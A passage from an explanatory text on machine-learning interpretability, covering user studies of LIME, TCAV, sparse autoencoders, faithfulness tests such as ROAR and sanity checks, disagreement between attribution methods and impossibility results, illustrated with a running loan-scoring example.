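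Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this helps people choose between two models that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting", and the other was a version trained after the researchers had removed many such words from the data. To see how the classifiers would do on texts from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages in each category.

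| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged the two classifiers by their results on the test posts would choose the wrong one. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler word-removal method, and the posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 users.

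Users were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did much better with submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the simpler method. In a follow-up, users marked words that the original classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds of deleting those words and retraining, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The three rounds took each chain of users about 11 minutes.

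The task suited the method because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism. Users might not object to a postcode in a loan model, because it looks like an ordinary financial detail unless they know who lives there.

### Concepts and internal features

Pixels and single words are often too small to describe what a large network responds to. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed testing networks with concepts that people choose. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" score:

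1. Collect some pictures of stripes and some random pictures.
2. Run them through the network and record the values of the neurons in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of values. The direction that leads towards the striped pictures is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score.

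Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) compares a model's internal activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, with those for random pictures to find a direction that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra photographs for which a small shift in that direction would raise the model's score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues repeat the test with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores aren't reliably different from those of random directions.

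The score measures how often a concept helps, but not how much. A similar test of debt in the lender's formula would give 0 both for applicants who lose 1 point per $10,000 of debt and for those who lose 2. The result also depends on the example pictures. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may partly represent fabric. TCAV can also only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

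Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model without listing them in advance. These networks are trained to rewrite the neuron values in a layer as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions "features", though they are patterns inside the model, not input variables. People or other language models label each direction based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model generated text saying that it was the bridge. This is evidence that the direction affects the output and doesn't merely accompany the topic.

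Such a dictionary is still an incomplete description. The directions active on a typical word or word fragment, fewer than 300 of them, reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the layer's values, so up to 35% was missing. A list of directions also doesn't explain how the model combines them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced connections between directions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time, and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

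## Measuring how explainable a whole model is

A curve, a surrogate tree or a list of concepts can describe a model accurately and still be of little use to the reader. Comparing models by how understandable they are, or requiring that a model be understandable, requires a way to measure how well people can understand it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, observe that evaluation has largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it" and propose three levels of testing.

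### Experts, lay people, or no people at all

In the most direct test, experts do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations, or bank examiners might look for discrimination in a lender's model. Researchers measure whether the explanations helped the experts find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing this benefit with that of explanations written by people. Success is strong evidence because the test measures what people want from the explanation. But such tests are slow and expensive, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. For example, an explanation that suits a scientist with days to study it may be useless to a doctor who has to decide quickly.

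A cheaper option is to give lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. Researchers can recruit many more participants and vary one thing at a time, such as how long people have to read. But the simplification may remove what made the real task hard. Someone who can predict a small loan model's decisions might not notice that a large one discriminates, and a choice between two explanations may only show which one people like.

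The cheapest tests involve no people and instead use a formal property of the model, such as its number of rules, as a proxy for how easy it is to understand. A computer can calculate such a property for thousands of models, but the result is meaningless if it doesn't track what people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly where experiments with people have already validated them. Most researchers use proxies without waiting for that validation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, report that the field relies heavily on formal measures and that user studies are comparatively rare.

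### Counting a model's parts

The usual proxy for a linear model's explainability is the number of features with nonzero weights. For a list of rules, it is the number of rules, and for a decision tree, it is the number of tests or the depth. Rudin gives a reason to prefer small numbers, that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two, but adds that smallness isn't useful in every domain.

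Lipton points out that a model's size and the length of the calculation for one prediction can be very different. A decision tree of depth 10 can contain 1,023 tests, but each prediction uses at most ten. So an applicant could check the decision about them in a minute, while a regulator who wanted to understand the whole tree would have to read all 1,023 tests.

Counts also don't allow comparisons between different kinds of model, such as whether seven weights are easier to follow than seven tests. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They used sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability, but ranked the methods mainly by predictive performance because they saw no objective way to compare interpretability across such different models.

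Interaction strength is another stand-in for explainability. If each feature has a separate effect, people can read the model one feature at a time. In the lender's formula, f = 2I − D − Z·D, the interaction Z·D accounts for only 3% of the variance in scores. The formula therefore counts as simple by this measure, even though Z·D is the term a regulator most needs to notice.

Researchers can also measure how accurately a surrogate of a fixed size imitates the model. If a tiny tree reproduces nearly all of a model's decisions, the model can't be very complicated. The surrogate tree from the previous section uses three tests and agrees with the lender on 16 of 18 applicants. A tree with only two tests, which approves anyone who earns at least $30,000 and owes at most $20,000, also agrees on 16. By size and accuracy, the second tree is the better explanation, but it wrongly approves the declined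 applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), whom the first tree correctly declines.

None of these measures takes account of what the features mean. Suppose the lender rewrites its formula as

f = 2u, where u = I − D(1 + Z)/2

and its files record only u, under the name "feature 17". Everyone gets the same score as before, and the model now has one feature and one weight. But a declined applicant who learns that feature 17 was 1 and should have been 2 has no idea what to change. A regulator who reads the list of features won't find the postcode. The original formula is longer, but people know what an income, a debt and a postcode are.

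Lipton calls the missing property decomposability, which means that each input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive meaning. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work on raw data. A linear model with such features may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Weights can mislead even when the features are plain. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

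### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability, Lipton's strictest test of readability, requires that a person can work through the model's calculation. Experimenters usually test whether people can predict the result, which is slightly easier. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how a given change to the input would affect the output, or find a change that would alter it. For the lender, a counterfactual question might be whether the declined applicant would get the loan after paying off $5,000 of debt. The answer is no, because the score would rise only from 2 to 3. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers.

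These experiments are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so participants can read off the answer. And if the model is usually right, people can predict its output by working out the right answer themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by testing people on new inputs, or on edited versions of the explained ones, and by choosing test inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

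Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them.

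Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a path of edits that leads to a different prediction, a "prototype" model that points to the most similar known case, and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same data split first by type of input and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
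|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Path of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 11 points, so some of the other methods may have effects too small for this study to detect.

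A correct explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one case, the model had rated a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced that word. The anchor didn't help them because it only covers reviews that contain "bittersweet".

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combination was among the best-rated explanations for tables, where it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

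### Simpler or more correct explanations

Experiments with people can also check formal proxies for explainability, such as model size. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people surrogates of a whole neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. Some saw a decision tree of depth 2 or 3, others a linear model with three or six weights, and others a mixture of the two. The smaller surrogates gave no significant advantage in predicting or changing the network's output.

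The kind of surrogate mattered more, but neither kind was always better. With the explanation on screen, people predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time from trees and 65.6% from weights. For wine, people who had to remember the explanation did better with weights (72.3%) than with trees (63.9%). When people were asked to flip the network's decision on a wine by changing one feature, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think trees suited the mushroom data because its relationships were less linear. The results may overstate how well people do with both formats, since another 300 people failed a comprehension test and did not take part.

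Baer and colleagues tested a different stand-in, the correctness of an explanation. They showed 200 people randomly wandering curves, each with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), and told them that an AI had classified the curves. There was no AI. The researchers had fixed each answer in advance, so they knew the true explanation exactly. Colours on the curve highlighted the part that supposedly decided the classification. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the real peak or valley. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more, half of which they would get right by guessing.

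| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Improving an explanation from 55% to 70% correct made no meaningful difference, because people barely beat guessing at either level. The study was too small to show whether 100% correct was better than 85%. Even with perfect highlighting, many people scored near chance, and only 12 of the 23 who got at least 80% right could describe the rule. Yet 37% of the people given the worst explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

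The task was deliberately abstract, whereas a doctor reading a heart trace would know what to look for in the highlighted part. Still, a developer can't assume that raising a method's correctness score will help users understand more.

### Clear models and overlooked mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether being able to read a model helps people catch its mistakes. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Every version made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

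In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately by accepting the model's predictions.

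The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference between the two groups disappeared.

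Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't see them, but the difference was not significant among those who had been warned.

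The participants were lay people using one simple model, and experts might behave differently. Being able to read the model helped the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Readability may therefore help a regulator who has time to study a model but distract a loan officer who has many applications to process.

### Readable models instead of explanations

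Rudin has other objections to explaining black boxes besides the argument that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. When a black box with a separate explanation goes wrong, its users have to troubleshoot two models. Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside information. The COMPAS rearrest score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. In a readable model, they could see that it was missing.

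Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes. Whether this prediction is right depends on how much accuracy interpretable models lose.

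Readable models usually lose some accuracy on tables of data. *TabArena* (2025) gives prediction methods Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often each one beats the others. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, reached 1292 at its best setting. LightGBM, a black box made of many trees, reached 1532, and the top method reached 1569. The 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM.

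The strongest competitors have since become harder to interpret. The top methods on the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods and 51 datasets, are large neural networks trained in advance for use on new tables. The highest-ranked, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons.

On some datasets, however, the choice of model hardly affects predictive performance. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods of predicting heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and four black boxes, including one of the new pre-trained networks, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the pre-trained network took 19 minutes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in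 Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were less accurate than black boxes, but only by a limited amount.

The loss also depends on which readable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and the black box XGBoost 0.974. The better of these two classic readable models trailed XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.19, depending on the dataset. The paper's own network, which it classes as fully interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and within 0.064 on the other.

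This makes it hard to prove, as Rudin's rule would require, that no readable model is good enough. Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, generally performed best at predicting numbers. No readable method was consistently best at predicting categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't indicate which method would be. A lender would have to try several readable methods before concluding that it needed a black box.

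Rudin's argument is harder to make for images and language. Unlike an income, a single pixel means nothing on its own, and no model small enough for a person to simulate can recognise photographs or write text well. Rudin concedes that neural networks have major advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too readily, because a transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term but lead to worse health care than an opaque one.

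### Language models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs tried to build interpretability into Steerling-8B, a language model that nobody could simulate. Madsen and colleagues used software to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of text with these concepts. They then inserted a layer for the concepts between the main body of the network and its output. Users can therefore see how much a concept contributed to each word's score, and strengthen or suppress the concept without retraining the model.

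The design also helps with the problem of removing words from a prompt. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked text, so a prompt with hidden words resembles its training data. The design also makes it possible to trace an output to related training data.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made training slightly less efficient, but the loss of efficiency didn't grow with scale. The layer contains 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and they estimate that it would contain less than 1% in the largest models. This estimate is an extrapolation to models such as Kimi K3, which has about 350 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

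They also report that larger models were more interpretable. These models predicted concepts more accurately, separated known concepts better from the unlabelled remainder, relied more on the concepts for their output, and represented them in ways that matched the human labels more closely. All four measures are formal proxies for interpretability, and none tests whether a person who sees the concepts can predict what the model will write.

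## Whether an explanation is true to the model, and what can be concluded from it

An explanation can be easy to follow and still misrepresent the model. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so researchers test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

If a model depends on the features that an explanation ranks highest, deleting those features should change its output quickly. Samek and colleagues used this test to compare sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers. In each of 5,040 photographs, they replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with random values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how far the score fell. They also deleted the highest-ranked words from 4,154 newsgroup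 posts and recorded the classifier's accuracy. Both measures fell faster when the ranking came from LRP than when it came from sensitivity. The test somewhat favours LRP, because replacing a whole patch is a large change and sensitivity measures only the effect of tiny changes.

We can run the same test on the loan. The declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1) has a low score, and swapping in the approved applicant's values (I=4, D=1, Z=0) in the order given by a good ranking should raise it quickly. If we swap income first, then debt, then postcode, the score goes from 2 to 4, 6 and 7. If we swap postcode first, then debt, then income, it goes from 2 to 4, 5 and 7. The Shapley values rank income first, so they do better than an explanation that ranks it last. But the first swap raises the score to 4 in every order, so a test that used only the first swap would not distinguish the two explanations.

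*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposes also running the deletion in the opposite order. With a good explanation, the score should hardly move until most of the picture is gone. The area between the two curves measures the explanation's quality. But the area also depends on how well the replacement for the deleted parts erases information without adding misleading patterns, so a small area doesn't prove that the explanation is bad.

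Deleting pixels, like other ways of removing features, creates unrealistic inputs, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the deleted pixels mattered.

### Retraining after the deletion

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and avoids this problem. It deletes the highest-ranked share of the pixels from every image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained on damaged images, their strangeness should no longer matter. The test takes a lot of computation, since training is repeated five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the deletions reached the informative ones.

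*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The methods included Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. When any of these three methods chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. There are several reasons to doubt the apparent conclusion that the methods mostly picked pixels that don't matter.

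ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained models, not the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats the result as evidence about which features are important in the dataset. In the earlier example, the telephone area code matches the postcode flag but isn't in the lender's formula. If we delete the postcode and retrain, the new model can use the area code and be just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly gives weight only to the postcode scores badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is removed.

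The deletions can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if an explanation method deletes exactly the bird from each photograph of a bird, the new model could still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

ROAR tends to favour blurry maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias as persistent. In the CIFAR-10 test, smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as the two best methods. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can make up for scattered missing pixels more easily than for one large missing patch.

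### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes what a model has learned should change when we destroy that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

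Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. Someone judging them by eye could easily have found them convincing.

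Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so the map retains features of the image itself. But the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

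Passing these tests doesn't show that an explanation is right, because even a map of meaningless numbers calculated from the weights would change when the weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that failing isn't conclusive either, since the results depend on the images and the task. The study used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On tasks like these, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

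### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one counting a bankruptcy towards the denial and the other counting it against. All but one of the 25 thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

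Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. The simplest is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For the loan, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference gave income 6, debt −3 and postcode −1. With the approved applicant who owes $20,000 as the reference, it gave income −2, debt 0 and postcode −2. The top two features by size of score are income and debt in the first explanation and income and postcode in the second, so the agreement is 1/2. Income, the feature they share, has opposite signs in the two explanations, although each is correct for its own reference.

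Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement isn't evidence that the methods are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied 116 directions that a sparse autoencoder had found inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews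 from these directions, and used three attribution methods to score how much each direction contributed.

The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed each direction inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The sizes of the attributions correlated with the sizes of these shifts at 0.28 at most, and their signs didn't reliably predict whether the preference would rise or fall. Some of the mismatch may arise because the attributions explained the classifier's output rather than GPT-2's.

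### When the tests disagree

Tests of faithfulness can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features, each on or off, that outputs 20 when all four are on. Turning off a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They scored three explanations of this output with three published tests:

- Infidelity compares the attributions with the actual changes in the output when the input changes. Here it is the average squared difference when one feature at a time is turned off.
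- Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the two highest-ranked features stay on.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the two highest-ranked features are turned off.

| Attributions for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
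| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The one that gives the exact effect of each single change does worst on the other two, because its top two features alone produce an output of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no test is correct in general. A list of scores could mean that each feature has a certain effect on its own, that the top features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. The right test depends on which of these the reader needs to know.

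US lenders that refuse credit must give the main reasons in a notice to the applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But lowering the credit use alone would reduce the score by 4, more than fixing either listed problem. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

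Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If two problems are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be unreliable for any attribution method with two properties:

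- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. To see the problem, take two models that score applicants by income alone, with straight lines between these points:

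| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1 | 3 |
| $30,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $35,000 | 3 | 1 |
| $40,000 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose we explain the score of someone who earns $30,000, with $40,000 as the reference. Both models give a score of 2 at $30,000 and 7 at $40,000, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 − 7 = −5 in both. But with $2,000 more income, the score rises to 2.4 in model A and falls to 1.6 in model B. By linearity, the example extends to models that add terms for other features. We can produce any attribution this way, because we can change the score at $40,000 without affecting the model's behaviour near $30,000. An attribution of zero is no more reliable as a guide to the model's behaviour. Debt, for example, got zero because the reference applicant owed the same amount.

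The theorem concerns a user who wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near an input apart, such as a rising and a falling score, from the attributions alone. It has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some reference inputs must have values of that feature outside the range that the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include models with either behaviour near the input and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these conditions, for any decision rule the user might adopt,

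specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's chance of recognising one kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of recognising the other, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin without looking at the model also gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, so attributions alone can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP isn't always wrong. For linear models, for example, attributions correctly show the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature within 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every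 test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Anyone who can run the model can try the change. Running it once with the applicant's income set to $32,000 shows whether the score would rise or fall. Broader questions need more runs. If there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. The test detects such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

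### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether an explanation of one prediction gives any information about the model's other predictions. The same group proposed the Explanation Cards described earlier.

Their definition starts from what the user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. P is the set of all models of that kind that give the observed prediction for an input, and E is the subset that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, when we draw a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that a model in P gives a set of outputs on the sample that no model in E gives. Otherwise, however many inputs we draw, the explanation almost certainly rules out nothing about the model's predictions on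 them.

A gradient is informative for linear models, because the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. But adding arbitrarily small wiggles to the linear function makes the gradient uninformative. We could give the model any gradient at an input by changing it in a tiny region around that input, without altering its predictions for the other inputs in the sample.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations:

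| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if their slopes are limited | A limit on the slope and on how fast it can change |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth, or a precision of 100% |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope if the counterfactual's score is also given |

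The closest counterfactual is informative even for the complex models in the table, because no input nearer to the original gets a different decision. But practical search programs aren't guaranteed to find it.

The SHAP result holds even though SHAP values with independent draws depend on the model's output far from the input. Apart from the average output, they depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A tree of unlimited depth can give any finite sample of other applicants any scores, using branches narrow enough to avoid all those inputs. The same argument works for any finite number of SHAP explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

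"Uninformative" has a strict meaning here. An anchor with 88% precision still means that 88% of the people it covers get the same decision, but it doesn't rule out any combination of decisions for a particular group of applicants, because all of them could be among the other 12%. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future work. To count as informative, an explanation only has to restrict the model's behaviour in some region where inputs have a nonzero chance of falling, however small.

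The practical remedy is to publish a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation. Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant that $7,500 more income and $5,000 less debt would give a score of 4.5. That alone doesn't guarantee any score for someone who misses either target, even by a dollar. If the lender adds that a $10,000 change in income or debt never moves the score by more than 2 points, the applicant can miss one of the targets by up to $2,500 and still reach the 4 points needed for approval.

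### Rankings that change with retraining

When two features carry nearly the same information, the same training procedure can produce equally good models that rely more on one or on the other. A ranking of features by importance can therefore be faithful to one model and still change when somebody retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, when features are correlated, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order without ties. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about some of the models or call the correlated features equal.

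A credit model might use income and the ratio of debt to income. When it is retrained with different random numbers, income can rank as the top feature about half the time and the debt ratio the rest of the time, so the main reason on a refusal notice could depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They recommend averaging SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting a tie when the averages can't separate two features. If the average importance of two features differs by Δ, and this difference varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, the number of models needed is about

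2.71 × σ² / Δ²

When the variation is three times the difference, this comes to 25 models. The average is useful for describing what the training procedure tends to produce. But a lender that uses one model still has to explain that model's decisions, even if another training run would have given different reasons.

### Testing a language model's own explanation

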